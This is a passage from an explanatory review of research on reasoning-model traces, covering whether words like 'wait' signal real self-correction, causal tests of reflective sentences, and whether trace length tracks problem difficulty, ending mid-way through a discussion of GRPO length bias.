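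These results count against the idea that "wait" is only decoration, but the word is still weak evidence of a mistake. If one step in ten contained an error, about 21% of the base model's "waits" and 24% of the final model's would follow an error, so roughly three in four would follow correct work. The researchers tested only planted arithmetic errors, and models may be worse at detecting their own.

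### When a model judges reflection

Researchers can also have another language model judge whether a sentence revises earlier work, instead of counting words. Kou and colleagues tested this approach on 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and a late zero-RL checkpoint, using labels agreed on by experts who didn't know which model had written each sentence. By the experts' labels, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% in the checkpoint. Labels from the main judge, Qwen2.5-7B, showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, mostly because it labeled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. Labels from a second judge, gpt-oss-20b, showed a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%, the same direction as the experts' labels.

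The reversal is a reason for caution about studies that rely on one unchecked judge. This concern applies less to Essential AI's study, because its researchers had compared their judge with human labels and found few false positives. The experts' figures are also imprecise because they come from only 60 sentences. The 95% interval for the 15.9% figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%.

### Why the counts differ

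Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models showed the most self-reflection, while Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in the same family. The main reason is that they counted different phrases, and a model can write "recheck" without writing "wait". Liu and colleagues' pilot study looked for "recheck" and "rethink" but not "wait", the word that Kou and colleagues later traced.

The studies also use different units, so their figures can differ even for the same behavior. If a base model wrote "recheck" once in every 100 responses, and responses averaged 500 tokens, the word would appear 400 times in 40,000 responses. With eight responses per question, about 39 of 500 questions would show self-reflection. Yet the rate would be only 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, which is near absence by the later study's standard.

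Prompts and sampling settings can also change the results a great deal. When Kou and colleagues gave the OLMo-3 base model a standard set of science and engineering questions with five worked examples, it wrote "wait" 0.03 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with about 5 on maths problems. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the final zero-RL model's rate from about 12 to 76.5, while the base model's rate stayed at about 5. Numbers from different studies are therefore comparable only if the prompts and sampling settings match.

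### What earlier appearance can and can't refute

Base models sometimes reconsidered their work without reinforcement learning, and OLMo-2 checkpoints could do so early in pretraining when given a cue. Reinforcement learning therefore did not create reflection in language models. The findings also suggest that a model can pick up words like "aha" and "wait" from its training text, which is the kind of ordinary explanation Kambhampati and colleagues look for.

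However, finding a few reflective phrases in the base model's output doesn't show that reinforcement learning contributed little. It can only reward runs that the model has already generated, so we should expect almost any behaviour it strengthens to have existed earlier in some form. That behaviour can be rare at first. R1-Zero's training used more than 5 million runs, so a phrase that turned up in one run out of 1,000 would have appeared in over 5,000 of them.

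R1-Zero may be more like the exception than like the other 17 runs. Its base model could write "wait", but DeepSeek found the word almost absent early in reinforcement learning and common later. Kou and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning on models above 32 billion parameters, and neither 2025 study of base models by Liu's group counted "wait". Measuring how often DeepSeek-V3-Base writes the word under DeepSeek's training conditions would show how much of R1-Zero's use of it came from the base model rather than from reinforcement learning.

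The origin of a phrase also doesn't determine whether it is useful. Children learn to say "let me check" by copying adults, and many of them do then check. OLMo-3's base model had probably learned "wait" from other models' traces, yet it wrote the word more than twice as often after an error as after correct work. The 17 runs show that models can improve without a particular word, but not that reflection is useless, and Kou and colleagues note that a model can reflect without writing the word. To test whether reflection helps, researchers can add or remove it, as Gandhi and colleagues did when they primed models with examples of reflective behaviour before reinforcement learning.

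## Whether reflective passages change the answer

Researchers have tried three kinds of test to see whether reflection has a causal role in a model's answer. The first compares the model's answer before a reflective passage with its answer afterwards. The second deletes the passage or stops the model from writing phrases such as "wait". The third corrupts a single step, or has the model write it again, to see whether the answer changes. Counts of "wait" can't show whether reflection has a causal role, and neither can tests that plant errors to see what prompts the word.

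### Answers before and after reflection

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They had another language model find every line that stated a possible answer and counted everything after the first such line as reflection. Human checkers agreed with about 94% of the 426 answers they reviewed.

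Over 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Averaged over the five problem sets, final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, although the text between the two made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens.

The counting method explains part of this result. Kang and colleagues counted every restatement of an answer as a reflection, so a model that writes "the answer is 5" twice in a row has produced a confirming reflection. Most first answers were also right, which left few to correct. The table shows the percentage of first and final answers that were correct for four of the models. MATH-500 is the easiest of the three problem sets.

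| Model | MATH-500, first → final | Olympiad Bench, first → final | AIME 2025, first → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2 → 97.4 | 72.7 → 80.3 | 67.9 → 70.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9 → 93.9 | 67.7 → 73.5 | 74.5 → 77.0 |
| Magistral-Small | 94.0 → 97.0 | 68.9 → 77.5 | 70.4 → 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2 → 98.4 | 78.4 → 82.6 | 85.8 → 86.2 |

On MATH-500, this updated version of R1 got 4.8% of its first answers wrong and 1.6% of its final ones, so reflection removed two thirds of its errors. On AIME 2025, reflection removed almost none. The MATH-500 result is somewhat uncertain because people disagreed with about 6% of the extracted answers, and some apparent corrections may come from first answers that the other model misread.

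The method also does not measure any reconsideration before the first answer. R1-Zero's "aha moment" came before the model had stated an answer, so Kang and colleagues would have counted that passage as part of the first try.

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces in which a model changed its approach partway with traces in which it didn't. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and used GPT-4o to look for changes of approach in 723,200 traces. GPT-4o found them in about 7.6% of the traces. Of those, 2.57% ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.44% of the others. The researchers describe such shifts as generally harmful.

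However, the overall comparison is misleading. More than four fifths of the shifts occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, whether or not it changed its approach. In maths, traces with a shift were correct 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the others. In crosswords, traces with a shift did better, at 20.1% compared with 9.6%, but another table in the paper, based on the same number of crossword traces, shows them doing about 6 points worse.

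Adjusting for differences between the maths problems reduced the deficit from about 18 points to 8. The remaining deficit doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model may be more likely to change its approach when a run has already gone wrong.

The researchers also defined a stricter "aha moment". Earlier checkpoints had to fail on the problem and rarely change their approach, and at the current checkpoint, traces with a shift had to do better than the average trace. Fewer than 2% of samples met these conditions. This is weak evidence about stronger reasoning models, because training raised this model's maths accuracy only from 31% to 35%, and the detector ruled out any trace without a cue such as "wait", a word that Qwen2.5 models rarely write. The paper also reports results for DeepSeek-R1, but it gives the rate of shifts as no more than 0.25% in the text and 4.96% in a table.

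### Adding, stopping and suppressing reflection

Researchers can test the effect of reflection more reliably by deciding which runs include it than by comparing runs where it appears on its own. After each of a small model's answers, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried it again with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% in maths, but by less than half a percentage point on crosswords and barely at all on Rush Hour puzzles.

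In maths, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If the second pass had been just another random attempt, gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out, so the second pass helped. But the cue also contains a version of "Let's think step by step", an instruction that can improve answers without asking a model to reconsider anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show which part of the cue mattered.

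Kang and colleagues cut reflection short by training a small model to recognise a possible answer and using it to end Qwen3-8B's trace as soon as one appeared. This saved 29.9% of the tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which means about a quarter more wrong answers. The drop is close to the 3.5 points that the same model had gained between its first and final answers, so the two results support each other.

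They then trained another small model to predict, from the question alone, which problems would benefit from reflection. On those problems, Qwen3-8B could continue until its third answer. It used 24.5% fewer tokens than normal, and its accuracy was 2.9 points lower.

Researchers can also block "wait" and similar tokens by setting their probability to zero at each step, so the model has to continue with something else. Kou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues as evidence that this barely reduces accuracy in models trained with reinforcement learning. Such a result would be weak evidence about reflection itself, because a model that can't write "wait" may write "but" or go straight to checking its work. Early stopping is a better test of reflection because it removes the whole passage, but it only covers text after an answer has appeared.

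### Resampling one sentence

To study reflection earlier in a trace, researchers can return to a particular sentence and have the model continue from there many times.

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. It writes, "There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, which makes 41." It then writes, "Wait, some numbers are multiples of both," subtracts the 8 multiples of 12, and correctly answers 33. Researchers want to know whether the "wait" sentence affected the answer.

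1. They keep the text up to and including the "wait" sentence and let the model finish 100 times. It answers 33 in 90 runs and 41 in 10.
2. They remove the sentence and let the model write its own next sentence and finish, again 100 times. It answers 33 in 60 runs and 41 in 40.
3. They notice that in 40 of the second set of runs, the model's new sentence made the same point, for example "But I've counted 12 twice." Of these runs, 36 ended in 33. The researchers leave them out because they don't show what happens without the idea.
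4. In the remaining 60 runs, the model answers 33 in 24 and 41 in 36. The correct answer therefore has a share of 40% without the idea and 90% with it.

The sentence raised the chance of a correct answer by 50 percentage points. Without the third step, the increase would have been only 30 points, because the model often generated the same idea again.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used this method with a distilled version of R1 with 14 billion parameters. A problem can have many possible wrong answers, so they measured the difference between the two whole distributions of answers:

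$$D = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

Here *a* is a possible answer, and *p* is the share of runs that end in that answer, with or without the sentence. *D* is zero if the sentence makes no difference. In the invented example, *D* is about 0.75, or 0.31 if the researchers keep the 40 runs that made the same point. *D* doesn't show whether the change improved the answer, so a sentence that misleads the model can also have a high *D*.

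Bogdan and colleagues chose ten hard maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers ran 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences containing plans, doubt or backtracking changed the answers more than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits. Its chance of eventually answering correctly declined over the next few sentences, then rose sharply in the thirteenth, where it started to convert the number to decimal. It got 419,430, calculated that this needs 19 bits, and noted the conflict with its earlier answer. After checking its arithmetic, it wrote that the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so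 the zero that would pad it to four bits doesn't count.

The researchers also blocked the model's attention to individual sentences and measured the effect on later text. Blocking the sentence that introduced a recheck of the first answer markedly affected the sentence that noted the conflict and the one that explained it, which suggests that the model used the earlier text as a reader would expect. However, blocking attention puts the model in an unusual state, and the results agreed only weakly with those from resampling (average correlation 0.20).

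These results are good evidence that some reflective sentences have a causal role, but they come from one model and 20 traces. The researchers also chose problems on which the model's answer was far from settled, and left out the part of each trace after which more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. Kang and colleagues looked only at text after a first answer, when there is often less left to decide, so the two studies are compatible. A "wait" near the end of a trace may deserve less attention than one in the middle of an unsolved problem.

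### Corrupting a step

The lowest estimates of how much of a trace matters come from a different test. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered the numbers in one sentence by up to 3 and made the model answer immediately. They measured how much this changed the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full trace. They then repeated the test with the numbers in all the earlier sentences altered as well, and averaged the two changes:

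$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')\big| + \big|P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big)$$

TTS stands for "True-Thinking Score". *C* is the earlier text, *s* is the sentence, *C*′ and *s*′ are the altered versions, and *y*\* is the model's original answer. The first part measures whether the answer depends on the sentence when the earlier text is intact. The second measures whether the sentence can lead the model to the answer when the earlier text is unreliable. If a sentence contained no numbers, the researchers removed it.

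Zhao and colleagues call a sentence "decorative" if altering it changed the probability of the answer by half a percentage point or less on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On problems from the MATH collection, nearly 60% of sentences were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These figures are the basis for the statement in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that 30% to 60% of steps had "minimal causal impact". The range is accurate, but it covers all kinds of steps, and most of the low-scoring ones were calculations.

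Some of the decorative sentences were checks. In one trace, a model simplified a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then verified the result. Altering the numbers in the verification barely changed its confidence. In other cases, after Zhao and colleagues altered the earlier text, the model ignored a correct check and gave a wrong answer. By changing the model's activations during such checks, they got it to give the right answer in up to 51% of these cases. A trace can therefore contain a correct check that the model doesn't use, which supports the critics' warning against taking checks at face value.

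But a test that makes the model answer immediately can miss a sentence's influence on later steps. In the counting problem, suppose researchers change "25 multiples of 4" to "27" and demand an answer at once. The model is unlikely to say 33 with either number, so the sentence gets a low score. If the model continued, the mistake could make the answer 35. Similarly, a model that has just written "Wait, some numbers are multiples of both" may still answer 41 if it has no chance to count them.

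Bogdan and colleagues compared the two approaches on their own traces. Forcing immediate answers made calculations appear to matter most and did not reveal the importance of the thirteenth sentence in the binary problem. Zhao and colleagues also found that later sentences tended to score higher, as one would expect if early sentences mostly affect the answer through the text that follows them.

The share of decorative steps measured on MATH may also overstate the share on problems that are hard for the model. When a model can answer correctly from the question alone, altering a sentence in its reasoning has little effect, and the earlier probe results suggest that models often reach an answer early on easy questions.

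Zhao and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring half of the sentences from finished traces and had Nemotron3-Super-120B answer from what was left. Accuracy barely fell, whereas removing the highest-scoring sentences reduced it quickly. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that much of the text in traces isn't useful and that "You can actually take it out." That is true of a finished trace, but the model that wrote the trace may have needed the removed text to produce the rest.

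A better test is whether a model can write the shorter trace itself. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 shortened traces. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average trace shrank by one third, from 732 to 488 tokens, though they describe this as a 66% reduction. The result suggests that the model had been writing a good deal of text it didn't need for these problems.

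### What models learn from examples of reflection

Reflection might also help a model learn even if it rarely corrects an answer. Kang and colleagues took traces that reached the right answer more than six times and cut them off at the first, second or later answer. They fine-tuned two models on each version, with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on traces cut at the sixth answer scored about 4 points higher than those trained on traces cut at the first. Nearly all of this gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. Training on more examples in which reflection fixed a mistake made no clear difference.

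They suggest that the extra text shows a model several ways to solve each problem. If so, training on examples of checking may improve a model's mathematics more than its ability to check answers. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in two models they examined, raising the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 and 4.6 points but the gain from reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Gandhi and colleagues found a larger role for reflection in their 2025 study of "four habits": checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player who has to make 46 from 3, 7 and 25 might add them, get 35, go back and try 25 + 3 × 7. The game suits a study of backtracking because players can check every attempt but often can't tell in advance which will work.

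With the same reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model improved much more than a Llama model of similar size. Qwen already tended to check its results and backtrack, while Llama rarely did. Llama caught up with Qwen when it was fine-tuned on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning. It did about as well when the examples ended in wrong solutions. Examples of similar length filled with meaningless tokens did not have this effect.

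Critics can point out that Llama didn't need examples that reached the right answer, so its later success is no evidence that it had learned from sound solutions. As with the swapped traces, a model can benefit from text that would mislead a person who trusted its conclusion. A model that backtracks after such training learned to do so from examples, which needn't have reached the right answer.

People who take reflection seriously can point out that the meaningless filler tokens didn't help, as they should have if only length mattered. The text that did help showed the model testing an attempt and trying something else, which is roughly what "checking" and "backtracking" mean. An example with a wrong final answer can still show this correctly. A player who makes 35, sees that it isn't 46 and starts again has made a sound check, even if no later attempt succeeds. Reinforcement learning can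 then reward the runs in which the habit leads to a correct answer.

The experiment therefore shows that a trace can contain a useful procedure without a correct solution, though people often expect to find the two together. It concerns habits rather than particular words, so it doesn't conflict with the zero-RL runs that barely used "wait". Researchers would need to resample the trained Llama model's checks and backtracking steps, as Bogdan and colleagues did with the distilled version of R1, to find out how much its answers depend on these habits.

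## Whether longer traces mean harder problems or more effort

Anyone can measure the length of a trace without reading it, and people often treat length as a measure of how much thinking a model has done. Length does measure computation, because the model runs through its layers again for every new token. With the same model, a trace of 10,000 tokens takes at least ten times as much computation as one of 1,000. Researchers disagree about whether models use the extra computation on the problems that need it.

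"Need" here can mean that an algorithm takes many steps to solve the problem, that people find the problem hard, or that the model is unsure of the answer. These often go together, but not always. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a grid with no walls between the start and the goal, which are three columns and one row apart. A person sees a path at once, but A\*, the search method whose logs the maze models imitate, still writes 25 lines because it explores all eight cells in the rectangle between the two points. If A\* always broke ties the same way, it would explore all 484 cells when the start and goal were in opposite corners of the 22-by-22 open area, though a person would find that path just as easily.

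Even the steps a problem seems to require can be a poor guide to its difficulty. In *m2sv*, Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026) asked models to work out from a map which way a street photo faces. They separated "structural difficulty", calculated from the junction's layout, from the difficulty people experienced, for which they recorded response times. More directions to choose from did not always make the task harder. After correction for guessing, the models did better with three options than with two or four, which Shin and colleagues attribute to the distinctive layout of T-junctions. A weak correlation between trace length and difficulty may therefore reflect a poor measure of difficulty.

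### Maze models on open grids

Palod, Kambhampati and colleagues defined difficulty as the number of operations A\* needs. They trained a small model on Wilson mazes with correct A\* traces, as in the earlier maze experiments, then tested it on 100 open grids. It solved five. On some of the easiest grids, it generated tokens until it filled its 32,000-token context window, without ever giving a valid path.

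A long trace can therefore accompany a very easy problem. An open grid was easy for A\* and for people, but it was unfamiliar to the model, which had been trained only on mazes full of walls. On an unfamiliar problem, a model may also fail to produce the token that ends its trace, and the trace is then long because the model failed to stop.

The researchers also tested the model on the five kinds of maze from those experiments and plotted the length of its traces against the length of the A\* traces. The two lengths visibly rose together on Wilson mazes, but the relationship disappeared on mazes with randomly placed walls. The researchers say it also disappeared on the Drunkard's Walk mazes. They conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data. On familiar mazes, the model approximately recalls its training traces, which were longer for harder mazes, but it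 has no suitable traces to recall on unfamiliar ones.

The paper relies on scatter plots and gives no correlation coefficients. In discussing the open grids, Palod and colleagues argue that if there were a correlation, the model's traces would be about as long as those of A\*. But correlation doesn't require equal lengths, since traces that were always exactly twice as long as A\*'s would correlate perfectly with them.

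Trace length may instead have stopped following difficulty because the model couldn't solve the mazes, not because they differed from its training data. A similarly trained model in Valmeekam et al. solved none of the random-wall or Drunkard's Walk mazes. A person who has no idea how to solve a puzzle can't spend time on it in proportion to the steps a solution would take, either. Separating the two explanations would require problems that are unfamiliar but still solvable. Kruskal and depth-first mazes would be good candidates, since Valmeekam et al.'s model solved more than half of each, but Palod and colleagues plot only Wilson and random-wall mazes separately.

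Large reasoning models can also produce traces of unexpected length on problems that should be familiar to them. According to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 generated about 300 more tokens when it had to square a number than when it had to add numbers and then square the result. The combined task includes squaring, so it can't need fewer steps. R1 was also less accurate on the combined task, so its shorter traces can't be explained by that task being easier for it.

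### Solving times in people and models

The best-known evidence that traces get longer as problems get harder comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, 2025), in which de Varda and colleagues gave the same problems to people and to reasoning models. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens, because a model's running time depends mostly on the hardware. An early version of the paper covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published one covers seven tasks. The table gives the approximate size of each task, with the two arithmetic tasks combined.

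| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning, such as ordering items from pairwise comparisons | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgements about causes | 144 | 58 |
| ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

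*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces correlated with people's solving times. Within a task, the average correlation was 0.57. Across the seven tasks, the correlation between average trace length and average solving time was 0.97.

The lower figure is more informative. Simple sums take people and models the least effort and ARC puzzles take both the most, so almost any measure that grows with the amount of material in a problem might rank the tasks in a similar order. Within a task, the problems are much more alike. A correlation of 0.57 can be turned into a probability if both measures follow bell curves:

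$$P(\text{same order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For two problems from the same task, the one with the longer trace would also have taken people longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship is real but far too weak to identify individual hard problems.

The correlation is weaker still for ARC. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the public data and found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 across five reasoning models. By the same formula, the longer trace would belong to the slower puzzle about 55% to 60% of the time.

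*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) extended the comparison to problems in which people look for the best explanation of some facts. Arthur chose these problems because their form doesn't show how hard they are, so a model can't just write more whenever a problem looks complicated. He also found that people's effort and the models' effort were related, more strongly when the models could explore several lines of reasoning.

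All of this could hold even if the text of a trace is not a true record. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers point out that traces often contain errors and nonsense even when the answer is right, and suggest that the real computation probably happens in a form other than language. That view is close to the one held by Kambhampati's group, but the researchers still describe the match between trace length and human solving time as one way in which the models think like people.

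### Models without reasoning training

If reinforcement learning taught models to match their effort to the problem, ordinary chat models should show a much weaker match. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested this with 14 models on the same tasks, except ARC. The average correlation with people's times was 0.64 for R1 and 0.34 for six smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. The researchers conclude that "human-like cognition" emerges from reinforcement learning and that imitation copies only the outward form.

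Their other results don't fit that conclusion well. The correlation was 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, and averaged 0.53 for six instruction-tuned models told to think step by step. So models without R1's training showed most of its correlation with people. One explanation is that people write longer solutions to harder problems, and models learn this from their training text. In that case, length would tend to reflect difficulty without being evidence of anything like human deliberation.

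The low figure for the fine-tuned models still needs explaining. Hu and colleagues argue that these models inflate their responses by a constant factor of about 2.44, whatever the problem. But a constant factor can't lower the correlation, which they calculated from the logarithm of length:

$$\log(2.44\,C) = \log 2.44 + \log C$$

Adding the same number of tokens, *C*, to every trace leaves the correlation unchanged, so the fine-tuned models must have changed how much they wrote on some problems relative to others. Their traces were about as long as R1's on average, but the lengths correlated only weakly with R1's from problem to problem. Trace lengths from these smaller models may therefore not mean what R1's do.

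### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026, PNAS published three letters criticising the study, along with replies from de Varda and colleagues. Hu and Wang summarise the letters and replies. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave similarly but work differently, and compared the models and people to a car and a bird. Hu argued that traces may be "performative scaffolding", which affects later text without representing the computations behind it.

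Vankov and colleagues argued that if a model needs its intermediate tokens, changing its effort level should change its accuracy. When they adjusted the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for problems as simple as 2 + 2. The researchers suggested that it had learned templates for how much to write.

De Varda and colleagues replied to Dujmović that the match in processing demands needs an explanation even if the mechanisms differ. They told Hu that a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its length to reflect how much processing a problem requires. They told Vankov and colleagues that length follows established sources of difficulty in arithmetic, and that a trace for 2 + 2 may be close to the shortest the model writes.

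The first two replies are sound, since a trace's length can roughly indicate how much work a problem took without showing how that work was done. But the same point limits what the study can show about thinking, because two systems may do more work on the same problems for different reasons. Length therefore can't show whether the steps in the trace explain the answer, which is the critique's main question.

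Hu and Wang repeated the effort test with GPT-OSS-120B and its smaller version, GPT-OSS-20B, at low, medium and high settings. The settings barely changed trace length in arithmetic and changed it only modestly elsewhere. If Vankov and colleagues got similarly small changes in length, their result doesn't show that the tokens were unnecessary, because they had removed hardly any.

Hu and Wang's own conclusion has the same weakness. The correlation with people's times stayed almost constant across the settings, which they take as a sign that it is a stable property of the models. But they wrote earlier that such a result would be uninformative if the settings failed to change the length of the traces. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

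Their comparison of arithmetic problems is more useful. It covers the four sources of difficulty that de Varda and colleagues used in their reply: subtraction instead of addition, carrying, a third number and a second digit. Traces were longer for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. This count overstates the evidence because it includes each comparison three times, once per effort setting, and the settings gave similar traces. Adding a number or a digit also makes the problem longer, so a model could write more without being sensitive to difficulty.

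Carrying avoids that problem because sums such as 42 + 35 and 48 + 35 are the same length, but only the second requires a carry. People took longer on sums with a carry when the numbers were written in digits, but there was no clear difference when they were written in words. The larger model's traces followed the same pattern, and the smaller model's did so less clearly. A fixed template for arithmetic wouldn't produce this pattern. A model could still have learned it from worked sums that spell out the carry, but its traces would then be longer where the calculation has an extra step, which is one of the things length might track.

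### Long traces and wrong answers

Trace length may be better evidence about the model than about the problem. Devic and colleagues proposed in 2025 that it could be a simple signal of a model's uncertainty. If so, long traces should end in wrong answers more often than short ones, and Wang's reanalysis supports this prediction.

Wang compared the lengths of successful and failed attempts with a standard measure called Cohen's *d*:

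$$d = \frac{\text{mean}(\log t_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{mean}(\log t_{\text{right}})}{s}$$

For models, *t* is the number of tokens, and for people it is the time taken. The denominator *s* is the typical spread of log *t* within each group of attempts. A positive value means wrong answers took more tokens or more time.

On ARC puzzles, *d* ranged from 1.47 to 3.13 across the four models with the most data. If log lengths follow bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen wrong trace would be longer than a randomly chosen right one 85% to 99% of the time. On the intuitive problems, *d* ranged from 0.59 to 1.42 across six models, which corresponds to 66% to 84%. The time people took barely differed between wrong and right answers, with *d* at −0.10 on ARC and 0.07 on the intuitive problems.

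Part of the effect comes from difficulty, because hard puzzles produce both longer traces and more mistakes. Wang therefore also compared attempts at the same puzzle. Successful human attempts at an ARC puzzle took about 27% longer than failed ones, while models produced longer traces when their answers were wrong. Some people apparently gave up early. The fastest quarter of failed human attempts had a median of 16 changes to the answer grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter.

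The data contain only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the same-puzzle comparison is between different models, adjusted for how much each one usually writes. It doesn't show that when one model tries a puzzle twice, the longer attempt is more likely to be wrong. For relational reasoning, the results depended on which fitting method Wang used, and each model made only five to eight mistakes, too few for a firm conclusion.

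Wang also found that, at the same length, wrong ARC traces contained 0.43 more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" per 1,000 characters than right ones. This fits the idea that the extra length reflects uncertainty. In relational reasoning, wrong traces were more repetitive, which could mean that the model was stuck. Either pattern gives a user a reason to check the answer, even if the text doesn't describe what went wrong.

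This complicates both sides of the argument. A user might take a long trace as a sign of careful work, but at least for problems like these, it is a reason to trust the answer less. Still, length isn't arbitrary, because it is related to something about the model's attempt.

### Traces that shorten on the hardest puzzles

Long traces are a warning sign only if a model writes more when it is likely to fail. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported the opposite for very hard puzzles. It tested models on puzzles that could be made gradually larger, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The traces grew longer as the puzzles got bigger, but near the size at which accuracy collapsed, they began to get shorter, although the models had room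 to write more.

The number of steps in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to calculate. With *n* discs, the shortest solution has this many moves:

$$2^n - 1$$

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves with 10 discs and 32,767 with 15. Each move follows from a short rule, so a larger puzzle requires many more moves but no new idea. A person who knows the rule might describe it instead of writing out every move.

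Alex Lawsen made a similar point about the models in a reply published the same month. He argued that complete lists of moves ran into the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution. These objections weaken the claim that the models couldn't solve the puzzles, but they have less effect on the evidence from the shorter traces. A model that stops once the answer gets too long still writes less as the number of steps increases, so its trace length no longer tracks the steps, even if stopping is reasonable.

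Writing shorter traces on the hardest puzzles doesn't make the models unlike people either, since Wang's data suggest that people also give up on puzzles that look hopeless. But the models he tested tended to write more when they failed. Both patterns can occur, because the Apple study increased a puzzle's size well beyond what the models could solve, while Wang compared successes and failures on a fixed set of puzzles.

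Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue" and that the results would be interesting to revisit. The article includes no measurements to support his claim. Even if he is right about the cause, the older models' traces did get shorter on harder puzzles, so length was a poor guide to difficulty for those models at those puzzle sizes.

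Kambhampati gave Quanta Magazine a different explanation. He thinks the Apple study exposed the "inference horizon", the limit on how many steps a model can follow after its training, and that newer models have extended this limit without learning the underlying method. His account and Bubeck's predict different results on much larger puzzles. If the limit has only moved, newer models' accuracy should still collapse at some larger size, and their traces may again get shorter. Outside researchers could test this without seeing the hidden traces, since they would need only the answers and token counts.

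### When length is useful evidence

Length is most informative when comparing traces from the same model, at the same settings, on similar problems that the model can usually solve. Suppose a model normally writes about 800 tokens to check an invoice but writes 6,000 for one of them. The invoice may be unusually complicated, its figures may conflict, or the model may be repeating itself. Length alone isn't enough to tell which, but each is a good reason for a person to look at the invoice.

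A short trace is less reassuring, because the problem may have been easy for the model, or the model may have failed to detect a mistake or stopped early on a problem far beyond its abilities. Comparing trace lengths between models is also unreliable, because models divide text into tokens differently and some habitually write more than others. Even for a single model, users would have to remeasure how length relates to errors after further training, especially if the developers had rewarded shorter responses.

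Palod and colleagues also say that methods for making models more efficient by shortening their traces may rest on a flawed premise, because length doesn't reliably indicate effort. But shorter traces save time and money whether or not we call the tokens "thinking". Boppana and colleagues found that by stopping a trace once their probe predicted the model's answer with high confidence, they could save up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

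## Why traces grow longer during reinforcement learning

Trace length can be a rough guide to how one trained model is coping with a problem. DeepSeek made a different claim, about the rise in R1-Zero's average response length during training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this increase was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications" and fostered behaviours such as reflection. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that responses grow because of how the training algorithm distributes the reward, and that people have mistaken this side effect for improved reasoning.

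### The length bias in GRPO

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used, the advantage *A*ᵢ of a response is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation. Without the two terms that restrain the update, the usual form of GRPO maximises this quantity:

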